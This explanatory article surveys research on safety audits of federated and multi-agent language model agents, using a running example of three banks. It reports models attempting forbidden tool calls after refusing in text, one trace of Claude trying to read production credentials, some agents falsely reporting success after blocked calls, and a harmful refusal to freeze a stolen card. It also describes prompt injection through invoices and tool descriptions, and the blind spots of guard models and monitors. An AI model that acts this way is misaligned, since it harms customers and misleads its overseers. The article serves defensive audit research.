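# Safety audits of multi-agent language model systems across training rounds

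## Language model agents, training rounds and audits

A safety audit of a language model system is a planned test of one version of the system against stated criteria, ending in a recorded verdict. When language models only produced text, an auditor could test just that text. Many now work as agents that read files, send messages and move money. Developers also retrain them in rounds, and organisations that are not allowed to share their data with each other can still train a shared model by exchanging updates to it. Every round produces a new version, which may act more or less safely than the last. An audit verdict applies to the version tested, so anyone who relies on it needs to know what a round can change.

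Research on this problem comes from two literatures that rarely overlap. Studies of training across many organisations mostly measure whether the resulting model writes harmful text. Studies of harmful actions by agents mostly use models that a single developer trained in one place, so findings from one literature may not hold in the other.

Suppose three banks want a common office agent that reads customer records, writes to customers and suppliers, and makes payments. None of the banks may share its records or logs with the other two.

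### Agents and how developers train them

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools and reading their results. The model produces only text, but some of that text is a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as a payment function with an account number and an amount. Ordinary software outside the model runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads before producing its next step.

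When a customer asks for a refund for a double charge, the agent opens the customer's record, searches the transactions, finds two identical charges, calls the payment function and writes a reply. The full sequence of actions and results is called the trajectory. *Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) represents a trajectory as a list of steps, each with four entries: the context, the action (a message or a tool call), the observation that came back, and the feedback, which often arrives only at the last step. An auditor needs the whole trajectory because the agent could send the customer a faultless reply after paying the wrong account.

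A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages, share memory or hand work to one another. A bank might split the work of handling a refund among three agents: one that reads incoming mail, one that checks the record and one that can pay.

Developers build the underlying model in two stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict the text in a very large collection. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Much post-training uses reinforcement learning, which *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes as a loop. The current model generates trajectories, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the expected score. The adjusted model then generates the next batch. During training, developers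 save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and evaluate them to decide whether to continue, change the set-up or accept a version.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation, so many projects keep the main model fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which expresses the change to a large table of weights as the product of two much smaller tables. An adapter is also small enough for the banks to send back and forth.

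### One federated round

Federated learning is training in which participants compute updates on their own data and a server combines the updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term with phones in mind, whose photos and typed messages were to stay on the device. Each participant is a client. Here the clients are the three banks, and some body that all of them trust runs the server. A round goes as follows:

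1. The server sends the current model, or the current adapter, to the clients. With a large population of phones it picks a random fraction each time, but three banks can all take part.
2. Each bank trains its copy on its own data, going over them once or several times.
3. Each bank returns the changed weights and keeps the data.
4. The server averages what came back into a new model.
5. The next round starts from that new model.

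In step 4 McMahan and colleagues weight each client by the amount of data it holds. They named the method federated averaging:

new model = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (nₖ/n)·wₖ

Here w₁ to wₖ are the models that the k clients return, n₁ to nₖ are the numbers of training examples they hold, and n is the total. If the banks hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 logged tasks, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If they return values of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50 for the same weight, the combined value is 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.17.

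This is exactly right in one simple case. If every client makes one small correction, computed over all its data, the average equals the correction a single trainer would have made with all the clients' data. But making one correction per round takes a great many rounds. McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 by letting clients make many corrections before reporting back, but then the equality no longer holds. They warn that averaging models can in general produce an arbitrarily bad one. To see when it does, they trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 examples. When the two networks started from different random weights, their average was poor. When they started from the same weights, their average had a much lower loss, a measure of error, on the full training set than either network. Federated averaging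 gives all clients the same starting weights in every round, which is the favourable case, though recognising digits is very different from deciding whom to pay. No bank has run the averaged model before the server computes it.

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant Agent Systems*, an Internet-Draft that is still a work in progress, Kale (2026) warns against averaging a LoRA adapter's two matrices separately across clients, because the product of the averages is not the average of the clients' updates. For example, if one client's matrices are the single numbers 1 and 3 and another's are 3 and 1, both updates equal 3, but the averaged matrices are 2 and 2, and their product is 4. Kale suggests freezing one matrix and training only the other, or multiplying each client's matrices together before averaging.

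Kale's version of the round also adds steps to the original algorithm. Each participant checks the configuration of the training task first and must refuse to contribute if required fields are missing. After the averaging, a coordinator decides whether the result may replace the current model, and an audit could inform this decision. A registry records the new version.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Fed-SE*, used federated learning to train agents in five environments, one per client: a simulated world with instructions to carry out (BabyAI), a web shop, a crafting game, a maze and the word game Wordle. In every round, each client let its agent attempt tasks, added the successful trajectories to those from earlier rounds and trained a LoRA adapter on all of them. The server then averaged the adapters with equal weights so that environments with many easy successes would not dominate.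 With Llama-2-Chat-7B, a small and now old open model, the average success rate after 20 rounds was 0.66, against 0.56 for federated averaging on a fixed set of examples. These averages are not plain means of the five environments' success rates, which would be about 0.61 and 0.45. Most of the gain came from the maze (0.28 to 0.80) and BabyAI (0.70 to 0.92), while Wordle stayed at 0.16.

Two of these design choices would matter to the banks. Equal weights give the smallest bank as much influence on the model as the largest, which is a problem if that bank is careless or malicious. The success filter raised the average considerably, since it fell to about 0.41 when Chen and colleagues removed the filter. But the filter checked only whether the task succeeded, so it would pass a refund that the agent completed after opening records it had no reason to open.

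### Federations and multi-agent systems

In a federation, many clients train and improve one model, whereas in a multi-agent system, many agents do tasks together. If the three banks train a model jointly and each runs it as a single agent, they have a federation but no multi-agent system. A bank that buys a finished model and sets up three copies to read mail, check records and make payments has only a multi-agent system.

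Federations and multi-agent systems also differ in what their participants exchange. Clients in a federation share updates between versions and keep the content of their tasks local, whereas agents in a multi-agent system exchange that content as they work. Yang and colleagues observe that most multi-agent methods assume agents can pass messages, trajectories and feedback to one another directly, which privacy rules between organisations often forbid. Kale also separates the two kinds of exchange, specifying only how learning is coordinated and leaving messages between agents to existing protocols.

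Some systems combine multi-stage workflows with federated training. In *Weaving in the Clouds*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) consider workflows whose stages depend on one another while the data sit in different organisations. They call data locality and workflow dependency "orthogonal", meaning that either can be present without the other. Their system uses federated learning to train LoRA adapters, and when it runs, a router on the server blends the specialised models according to the input. If the banks used a similar system, a payment agent at one bank might act on a confirmation from an agent at another. A wrong transfer might then result from the latest training round or from a misleading message, and an auditor would need different tests to find out which.

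### What a round can change

The training rounds described so far change a model's weights. Yang and colleagues argue that this definition of a round is too narrow for agents. They divide an agent into five components, any of which clients might improve together. Most of the examples below are theirs, and their running example is a group of banks whose agents verify customers' identities.

| Component | What it contains | What a round might bring to a bank's agent |
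|---|---|---|
| Policy | Weights or adapters, prompts, workflow | A newly averaged adapter |
| Memory | Experience that the agent retrieves for similar tasks | Advice to standardise the transliteration of names before searching a registry |
| Tools | Functions the agent can call, with their descriptions | A merged description of the payment function and its success rate across banks |
| Reward | The local evaluator of trajectories | A rule that a dialogue is non-compliant if the agent reveals which field failed a check |
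| Structured knowledge | Explicit concepts, rules and skills | A rule that three failed one-time codes lock an account for 30 minutes |

In each round of this scheme, each client computes an update with one block per component, the server aggregates the updates, and each client adapts the result to its own agent. Any block may be empty, and federated averaging is the special case in which only the policy block is filled. Text and rules cannot be averaged arithmetically, so the server has to merge them, often with a second language model.

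A system can therefore change even if its models do not. In *Synapse* (2026), agents with fixed language models learn patterns of tool use locally, and a coordinator updates a common compendium of tool knowledge and sends it back to all of them. Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta (2026), in *Typed Federated Artifacts for the Agentic Web*, do something similar for fixed models of different kinds, writing that "the artifact, not the model, is the unit of exchange." Yang and colleagues describe a shared tool description as an instruction to every agent that reads it. Suppose a merged description tells the banks' agents that small refunds need no confirmation. Comparing the weights before and after the round would show no difference, but the agents might start paying refunds without asking.

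A change to the reward component is harder to notice because it may not affect the agent's current behavior, even though it alters the scores used in later training. The adaptation step adds another difficulty, because each client may receive its own version of the shared material and then fit it to local tasks. After one round, the three banks could be running three different systems, none identical to the one on the server.

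Most of the evidence that this happens in practice still concerns weights. Yang and colleagues count federated fine-tuning of weights as established. For memory, tool use, rules and skills, they found only first methods, mostly in preprints, and they found none for evaluators of agent trajectories. They also note that in the typed-artifacts study, a simple retrieval method beat every routing variant that used a language model.

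### Audits, benchmarks and monitoring

For the banks, "a specific version" has to mean the weights plus the prompts, memory, tools and rules used with them. An audit needs criteria, for instance that the agent never pays an account missing from the customer's record and never sends customer data outside the bank. The auditor writes scenarios that make those criteria hard to meet and runs the agent through them with simulated accounts. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, labels each trajectory safe or unsafe. The unsafe-action rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent attempts or completes a forbidden action. Attempts count because a payment that failed for lack of funds in the test might go through in use. If the agent attempts or completes a forbidden action in 6 of 500 scenarios, the rate is 1.2%. The auditor then records whether the version passes under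 the limit set beforehand.

Unlike a safety audit, a capability benchmark measures how often the agent completes the task. A trajectory can score well on the benchmark but fail the audit, for example when the agent settles an invoice correctly but attaches a customer's file to the confirmation. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two in their account of how developers evaluate checkpoints. Developers use capability validation to check whether a measured gain is real, and risk auditing to find adverse changes that the gain may hide. Version acceptance is a separate decision based on both. Their risk auditing is broader than a safety audit as defined here, since it also covers lost skills and leaks of training data. They advise testing a candidate and its reference version under matched conditions, because prompt formatting or software settings alone can change scores.

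Monitoring means watching what a system does while it runs. A monitor at a bank sees real customers and payments and may be able to stop a transfer before it leaves, but sees only the situations that happen to arise. An auditor works on a saved version of the system and can stage a situation that may come up once a year, such as a supplier's invoice with hidden instructions to the agent, but must think of it first. A bank can also monitor its own agent in full, while an outside auditor may never see the trajectories that privacy rules keep inside the bank.

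Audits also differ in when they happen. A one-time evaluation is a single safety audit of the final version, after post-training and before release. In federated training, someone has to decide which version is final, and Kale's draft requires every training task to state its maximum number of rounds in advance. Auditors can instead test successive versions, after every round or after some of them, and compare the results. Safety drift is a decline in safety between versions. It is called alignment erosion when it builds up from many small losses over many rounds. Neither term covers an agent that starts a task well but misbehaves partway through, because the version doesn't change during the task.

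## Harm done through tool calls

To compute an unsafe-action rate, an auditor needs a definition of an unsafe action that works the same way for every version of the system. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, offer one in the course of building SafeAudit, a method for finding gaps in safety tests. A user gives an instruction u while the environment is in state s, and the agent responds with a sequence of tool calls:

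τ = (t₁(a₁), t₂(a₂), …, tₘ(aₘ))

Each t is a tool and each a is the set of arguments the agent passes to it. A judge J then gives a verdict on the whole case:

J(u, s, τ) = safe or unsafe

Action-level harm is present when the verdict is "unsafe" because of the agent's tool calls, regardless of what it writes alongside them. The verdict depends on the calls, the state of the environment, and the user's instruction. For example, a bank's agent that pays €4,000 into a supplier's account acts correctly if the user asked it to pay that supplier. The same call is unsafe if the supplier closed the account last month, or if the user only asked whether the invoice was right. An auditor who sees only a log of calls could not tell these cases apart.

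A tool call can do damage the moment it runs, whereas harmful text usually does damage only after somebody reads it and acts on it, so a filter can remove it first. Chen, Yan and colleagues give the example of an agent that transfers funds to an outdated or ambiguous account number. A filter on the agent's language would miss this error because it is in an argument of the tool call.

The definition doesn't specify how the judge decides. *TRACE* (2026) distinguishes tests of whether a call obeys explicit constraints from tests for wider evidence of risk across a long trajectory, such as a gradual change in what the agent is trying to do. For the banks, "never pay an account missing from the customer's record" is an explicit constraint. Checking calls against explicit constraints gives repeatable verdicts, which makes versions easy to compare, but it detects only violations of constraints that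 someone has written down.

### Six kinds of harmful action

An audit of the banks' agent would have to detect at least these:

| Kind of harm | Example | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden call | An agent with permission only to read mail calls the payment function | The list of permitted tools |
| A permitted call with wrong or harmful arguments | The agent pays an invoice into an account that the supplier has closed | The arguments and current records |
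| Disclosure of private data | The agent includes a customer's file in a query to an exchange-rate service | Rules on who may receive which data |
| An irreversible act without authorisation | The agent closes a customer's account and nobody has approved it | The record of approvals |
| Obedience to instructions hidden in a tool result | An invoice contains a line telling the agent to change the payee, and the agent does so | The tool results as well as the calls |
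| Steps that are harmless singly and harmful in sequence | The agent reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary outside the bank | The whole trajectory |

Ordinary software can detect some harmful tool calls from the call alone. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 software checks, one for each tool in their experiment. They look for signs such as a request for protected health data, an empty approval field or an unapproved outside recipient. The checks always give the same verdict on the same call, but they take its text literally. Some look for words like "bypass" or "evade", so they might flag a compliance officer's search for customers who bypass a payment limit. The approval check catches an empty field or an entry such as "skip_approval", but it would accept an invented ticket number that looked genuine. To catch that, the judge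 would need the bank's list of real approvals, which is part of the state s.

An agent can also use a permitted tool on something off-limits, such as another customer's record. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) test for this with 210 tasks in office work, finance, healthcare and other areas, placing plausible but off-limits files and records next to the right ones. Of their 3,094 rules on what agents may do with these resources, 1,511 concern using the wrong resource and only 76 concern acting out of order or without authorisation. A good result would therefore be much weaker evidence that agents avoid unauthorised account closures than that they avoid mixing up records.

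Hidden instructions can reach an agent by more than one route. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a web page that tells the agent to reset an administrator's password and a weather tool whose description contains an order to forward the user's email. This kind of harm is defined by its cause, so it overlaps with the others. For example, an agent that changes a payee because of instructions in an invoice has also made a call with harmful arguments. *ToolSafe* (2026) deals with the overlap by asking a checking model three separate questions about each proposed call: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a third-party attack, and whether the call itself is safe. Separate answers help developers because a malicious customer, a doctored invoice and a plain mistake need different fixes.

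### Attempted, blocked and completed actions

An agent attempts a harmful action when it issues the tool call. Controls outside the model, such as a permission check in the payment software, may then block the call. If the call takes effect, the action is completed. Some attempts fail for other reasons, so there can be more attempts than blocked and completed actions combined.

An auditor should count attempted, blocked and completed harmful calls separately. Suppose one version of a bank's agent attempts a forbidden payment in 20 of 500 scenarios and the controls block 18. The next version attempts one in 60 of 500 scenarios and the controls block 58. Both versions complete two forbidden payments, so counting only completed payments would hide that the new version tries three times as often and that the bank now depends much more on its controls. If attempts had stayed level while completed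 payments rose, the fault would more likely lie in the controls than in the model.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured this difference by running the same scenarios with no controls, with silent logging, and with controls that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. Blocking had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls, although the samples were too small to reliably detect an effect below 10 to 13 percentage points. It reduced the share of runs in which a forbidden call ended with personal data in the model's reply. With a neutral system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model), the reduction ranged from 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31 points for GLM-4.7.

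One trace shows why blocked attempts still deserve attention. Claude recognised the prompt as manipulative and wrote that it should not help bypass security. It then tried to read four production credentials anyway, reasoning that access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The controls were on in that run and blocked the calls, but without them Claude would have handed over the credentials.

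In preliminary observations, Cartagena and Teixeira also saw that some models stop after a blocked call, while others try a different tool or report that the task succeeded. An auditor therefore has to decide whether ten retries of one payment count as one attempt or ten. The unsafe-action rate counts them as one because it counts scenarios. A separate count of calls would show how many times the model tried.

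### Refusal in text and refusal in action

The GAP benchmark was designed mainly to test whether models that refuse harmful requests in text also avoid the corresponding tool calls. If they did, auditors could keep using text tests, which are easier to run. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals. Each field had seven scenarios containing requests for forbidden data. Five used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and two made the request directly. They ran each scenario with a neutral system prompt, one that added safety instructions, and one that encouraged tool use. Including control tasks that requested only permitted data, the experiment produced 17,420 usable runs.

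Software gave each run two scores. The first recorded whether the model attempted any forbidden call, even if a control blocked it. The second recorded whether the model's final reply contained a refusal and none of the personal data planted in the tools. A run shows a gap when the final reply passes but the model attempted a forbidden call. Each table cell gives percentages for the neutral, safety and tool-encouraging prompts, in that order.

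| Model | No forbidden call attempted | Refusal in text with a forbidden call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 / 95 / 74 | 2 / 1 / 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 / 73 / 16 | 21 / 7 / 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 / 57 / 24 | 4 / 5 / 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 / 38 / 50 | 4 / 7 / 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 / 64 / 25 | 8 / 6 / 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 / 60 / 15 | 7 / 4 / 8 |

Even with the safety prompt, models attempted the forbidden call and then refused in their final reply in 219 runs, about 5% of the roughly 4,500 harmful runs with that prompt. Every model did so at least once. How far a refusal can be trusted as a sign that no forbidden call was attempted depends on the model. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused (79%), compared with 7% for Claude.

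Tools run before the final reply, which weakens the result somewhat. A model may fetch patient records, notice what they are and then decline to show them, and the scoring does not distinguish this from an insincere refusal. In 167 of the 219 runs the model made exactly one forbidden call, which fits either explanation. Cartagena and Teixeira reply that the call is itself the violation, because in real use the query reaches the database whatever the model writes afterwards. That is right for an audit of actions, but it means the benchmark shows harm without showing what the model was trying to do. The tools were also simulated and returned everything without checking permissions, and each run began with a single English request.

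Gupta and colleagues separated refusal from action more cleanly by testing them in different conversations. They wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, in groups of three. Each group presents the same request as plain chat without tools, as a normal request with tools, and as a request with tools under pressure or jailbreak-style framing. They tested five open models: Qwen3-14B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-70B, Command R 7B and Gemma 3 27B. For each model, they took the harmful requests it refused in chat and measured how many led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools. With normal prompts, the share ranged from 10% for Command R to 52% for Qwen. Under pressure, it rose to 66% for Qwen, did not change for Llama and Command R, and fell slightly for Gemma.

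The published rates imply that Qwen made an unsafe tool call on about 62% of the requests it had not refused in chat and 52% of those it had. For Llama the figures are about 48% and 23%. Refusal in chat therefore predicted fewer unsafe calls, but only weakly for Qwen. An auditor could not have seen this difference between the models from the chat results alone, because Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of harmful requests in chat, 75% and 76%.

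Some of the gap between the tool and chat versions may come from the wording of the prompts, since only the tool versions named particular tools. Nobody ran the calls the models wrote, and no instructions arrived through tool results.

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training affects a model's text more than its choice of tools, and that partly separate processes produce the two. Gupta and colleagues looked for this separation inside their five models. Earlier research had found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. In four of the five models, that pattern was weaker when tools were present, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls. But restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models. In Gemma it prevented 90%, mostly because the model stopped calling tools at all. A weakened refusal signal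 therefore explains at most part of the gap.

All eleven models in these two studies came from single developers, and none had been trained by several clients through federated averaging. The size of the gap in these models therefore cannot be used to predict its size in an averaged one. The gap does mean that text refusals are the wrong measure if the banks want to know about payments.

### Harm that only the sequence shows

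The GAP scoring looks at one call at a time, so it cannot find harm that several permitted calls produce together. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, give this a formal definition. They call it safety drift, but since that term already refers to a decline between versions, sequence-level harm is a clearer name. It occurs when

safe(aₜ | contextₜ) = true for every step t,

and yet the trajectory as a whole violates a safety property. Here aₜ is the action at step t, and contextₜ is its immediate context. Their example is an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. It searches the database, reads customers' emails, saves a working file and sends the result through an outside email service. Each step is reasonable, but the message contains raw customer data.

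The word "immediate" matters because whether a harm counts as sequence-level depends partly on how much context the checker retains. A checker with a record of what the agent had read would flag the last step, and the harm would then be an ordinary disclosure visible in a single call. SafeAudit's definition already covers such cases because its judge receives the full sequence τ.

Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 trajectories from a Claude Sonnet agent working on 40 simulated tasks. At each step, they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. Fixed rules used this record to assign a risk level, the highest being a violation. All 100 trajectories in research and communication tasks reached a violation, as did 80 of 100 in data handling, but only 4 of 90 in system administration and 2 of 67 in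 debugging. A language model that judged each step with no memory of earlier ones detected 53% of the violating trajectories in the test set and wrongly flagged 38% of the safe ones. A monitor that tracked the agent's accumulated state detected 95% and wrongly flagged 12%.

These figures probably overstate both the danger and the monitor's advantage. The labels were based mainly on tool names and file sensitivity, without regard to what an email contained, so an agent that carefully removed customers' details before writing to a colleague could still have been labelled as committing a violation. The monitor used the same description of risk as the labels, which favours it over a judge that used a different definition of harm. The test set was also small, with 38 violating trajectories and 34 safe ones. Dhodapkar and Pishori add that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised,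 but this follows from their mathematical model, in which exposure to data never falls and violation is permanent. They did not observe this in the 357 trajectories, about half of which ended without a violation.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, treat risk as something that builds up along a trajectory, and they avoid labelling individual steps. A second model reads the trajectory as it unfolds, and a small network uses that model's internal activity to estimate the probability that the whole trajectory will turn out unsafe:

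qₜ = P(unsafe trajectory | steps 1 to t)

Li and colleagues trained the network to detect unsafe trajectories using only labels on complete trajectories. On ATBench, a collection of multi-turn trajectories with tool use, it detected 92% of the unsafe ones with Llama-3.1-8B as its reader. Llama Guard 3, a model made to check prompts and replies, detected 5%. The same version of the network flagged 41% of unsafe trajectories before they ended, compared with 55% for AgentDoG, a competing checker, though the network's scores on partial trajectories separated safe from unsafe better overall. Its risk scores rise during unsafe trajectories, but this is weak evidence that risk accumulates, because the network was trained to give later stages of those trajectories higher scores.

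A user can deliberately cause harm through a sequence of steps by splitting up a request. *Unsafer in Many Turns* presents a test set that turns single harmful requests into attacks spread over several turns, and reports that agents with tools were substantially less safe under these attacks. An audit made only of single requests would miss this weakness. If the steps are divided among different agents, even the complete trajectory of one agent may not be enough to reveal the harm.

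### What existing tests and guard models miss

SafeAudit was built to estimate how much unsafe behaviour existing test sets leave undiscovered. Chen, Yan and colleagues work in four steps:

1. A language model lists plausible workflows for a given set of tools and ways in which each could go wrong.
2. It turns them into concrete test cases with varied users and situations.
3. Another procedure extracts short safety rules from an existing test set, each one enough to prevent an unsafe behaviour which that set already covers.
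4. The agent runs the new cases with these rules added to its instructions one after another. Cases that stay unsafe to the end count as uncovered.

The workflows go wrong at different points. During lookup, a search may return two suppliers with the same name, and the agent may pick one without asking. During execution, it may use an amount that was correct three steps earlier but no longer is. Afterwards, it may never check that the payment went through. The users are mostly well-meaning, and some have told the agent to resolve any ambiguity itself.

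Chen, Yan and colleagues applied the method to three published test sets with four environments each. More than 20% of the new cases remained unsafe under the old rules, and about 11% of the patterns were new to the existing sets. A model wrote the new cases to provoke failures, so the 20% does not measure how often an agent would fail in a bank. It is also not a share of all possible failures, which nobody can count. The main experiments used small and now old models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B, and a small model may break a relevant rule because it follows instructions poorly. However, a case left the pool at its first safe verdict, so a lucky run could only lower the count of unsafe cases. The qualitative finding that matters for the banks is that an agent can pass a test set and still fail with the same tools when the user or the records change slightly.

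Coverage also depends on what checks the results. Many developers rely on a guard model, which *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes as a separate safety model that checks another model's inputs or outputs without changing that model. Most guard models were trained on conversations. In TraceSafe, Chen, Huang and colleagues tested seven of them, along with 13 general models given the same checking task, on more than 1,000 tool-calling trajectories in 12 risk categories. They started with trajectories in which an agent had completed a task correctly, then used a program to edit one step, for instance by adding a password to a weather query or replacing a tool's name with an invented one. They therefore knew exactly which step contained the fault.

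When asked only whether a trajectory was safe, guards tended to miss unsafe trajectories, while general models tended to flag harmless ones. The Llama guard correctly passed 98% of harmless trajectories but recognised only 19% of unsafe ones. GPT-5 mini recognised 86% of unsafe trajectories but passed only 17% of harmless ones. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe cases was between 48% and 59% for every model, when chance would give 50%. Most of the guards had a slightly higher average on this question than most of the general models, although the study's abstract claims that general models consistently beat guards. Results improved when the models had to choose between "harmless" and four named groups of risk, with Qwen3-14B reaching 84%.

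Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that guards struggle mainly with the structure of tool calls, which arrive as nested lists of names and values. A model has to work out what belongs where before it can detect that a password has been sent to a weather service. Scores on their test correlated strongly (0.80) with skill at handling structured data and hardly at all (0.05) with resistance to jailbreaks. A correlation across some dozen models can't establish a cause, and the edited steps may be easier or harder to detect than an agent's own mistakes. Several of the 12 categories are faults in the tools more than harms, such as a missing note on whether a value should be a number or text. Still, a guard's good record on harmful conversation is no reason to expect it to detect a wrong account number.

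### Hard cases for the definition

An agent might ask "Shall I close this account?" and close it before the customer answers. A reviewer who reads only the text might give it credit for asking. Under SafeAudit's definition, the sequence is unsafe if closing the account needed approval, because neither the instruction nor the state contained any approval when the call ran. The judge therefore needs to know when each message and call occurred. Final replies alone would not be enough, since by then the agent may be reporting that the account is closed.

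An agent is harder to judge when its user has waived confirmation in advance, as some of SafeAudit's simulated users do. "Pick whichever supplier account looks right" is an instruction, so the judge has to take it into account, but it is unclear whether it authorises a guess between two accounts with €50,000 at stake. The definition cannot settle this, so the auditor has to decide beforehand which acts a user may delegate and which always need fresh confirmation, and keep that decision fixed across versions.

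An agent that refuses every task makes no harmful calls, so its unsafe-action rate is zero, but this does not show that it can tell a permitted payment from a forbidden one. Much of Claude's lead in the GAP results came from making no calls, which it did in 74% of the harmful runs with a neutral prompt. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in 11% to 24% of runs. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools. That may be too harsh, because most of their scenarios forbade any call to the data tools, so making none was the right response. The runs in which Claude did make calls may also have been the hardest ones for it.

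Harmless tasks help to separate caution from inability. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, which made its overall rate of unsafe calls low, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on just 40% of harmless requests, against 83% for Llama. Liu and colleagues build task completion into their score:

score = safety × (0.70 × completion + 0.15 × correct actions + 0.15 × stability under disturbance)

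An agent that breaks no rules and completes nothing can score at most 0.30. But readers can't tell from a single score why a result is middling. An agent with a safety score of 0.6 that does everything else perfectly gets 0.6, and so does a perfectly safe agent whose other results average 0.6. The banks would want to see the unsafe-action rate alongside the completion rate on legitimate tasks, particularly after a training round that improved one of them.

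Refusal can also be harmful. If a customer reports a stolen card and the agent declines to freeze it, the agent makes no tool calls and the thief keeps spending. A check for forbidden calls will find none. A judge that also considers the instruction and the state can label the case unsafe, provided the auditor's criteria include a duty to act.

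## Harm that arises between agents

In a multi-agent system, every agent can keep to its own rules while the system as a whole does something its owner forbids. Suppose one of the banks divides its correspondence between two agents. The records agent may open any customer's file and answer questions from colleagues inside the bank, but has no tool for contacting anyone outside. The mail agent may write to customers and suppliers but cannot open files. Then a courier firm disputes a payment:

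1. The courier asks by email why the bank paid €400 less than the invoice.
2. The mail agent asks the records agent what happened.
3. The records agent opens the file of a customer whose delivery failed and returns a summary, including the customer's address, balance and complaint.
4. The mail agent pastes the summary into its reply to the courier.

A bank's records agent gave a summary of customer data only to the mail agent, which opened no files and emailed the summary to a permitted supplier. Customer data left the bank, yet separate audits would pass both agents, because the records agent can't send anything out and the mail agent has nothing confidential to send on its own. A rule against mailing customer data would help only if the mail agent could recognise such data, and the summary had no label. To find the fault, an auditor needs both agents' trajectories, joined at the message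 that passed between them.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts such cases into a small formal model. A rule (S, T) means that a team holding every capability in S also gains the capabilities in T. The closure cl(A) contains everything a team can reach from the starting set A by applying the rules repeatedly. Let r stand for reading records, m for sending external mail and f for the forbidden disclosure, with the single rule ({r, m}, {f}). Then:

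cl({r}) = {r}

cl({m}) = {m}

cl({r, m}) = {r, m, f}

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is simple and that security researchers have long studied privilege escalation through combined capabilities. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) states the same principle for security in general, and Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, derive it from the theory of computation. These works establish that a team is not guaranteed to be safe even if each agent passes its own audit, but they do not show how often teams do harm. Spera's model counts a team as unsafe if it could disclose data, even if it never does, and that standard would rule out most useful office systems.

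In *Train Locally, Learn Together*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built teams from four copies of Qwen3-8B with different role prompts and judged the last agent's answer to harmful requests. They tested text, not tool calls. In one team the agents worked in sequence, and in the other, three analysers reported to a synthesiser. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer.

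| Test set | One model alone | Four in sequence | Three reporting to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 59 | 82 | 87 |
| JailbreakBench | 44 | 79 | 89 |
| OR-Bench (toxic requests) | 21 | 24 | 27 |
| HarmBench | 17 | 18 | 20 |

The rise is large on two test sets and slight on the other two. The comparison changes both the prompts and the number of agents, so some of the rise may come from role prompts that tell each agent to work on an answer.

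Harm between agents can arise when agents pass on and amplify an error, when a check is lost as one agent hands a task to another, or when some agents work together against the team's goal, and each of these needs a different test.

### Errors that spread

*HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a single altered output spreads through a simulated finance office. Seven specialist agents handle policy, customer service, risk, compliance, fraud, financial analysis and portfolios. A router sends each request to the specialists required to review it. A fixed program then approves or rejects the request, and it must reject if a required specialist objects.

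Rahman and colleagues ran every request twice from the same database state, once clean and once with some interference, such as a lowered risk rating or a swapped account number. They scored how much each agent's output differed between the two runs, averaging a rule-based comparison of numbers, wording, names and verdicts with scores from two language models. From these they computed:

local harm = sum of the scores of the attacked agents

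global harm = sum of the scores of all agents that took part

amplification = global harm / local harm

If the interference affects only the attacked agents, the ratio is 1. The study covered four kinds of interference, with three scenarios for each. These are the averages without any defence:

| Interference | Attacks that got through | Local harm | Global harm | Amplification | Damage score (0 to 1) |
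|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised specialist | 58% | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 | 0.18 |
| Several colluding specialists | 69% | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 0.30 |
| Corrupted shared context | 71% | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 0.33 |
| Delayed or persistent trigger | 60% | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 | 0.49 |

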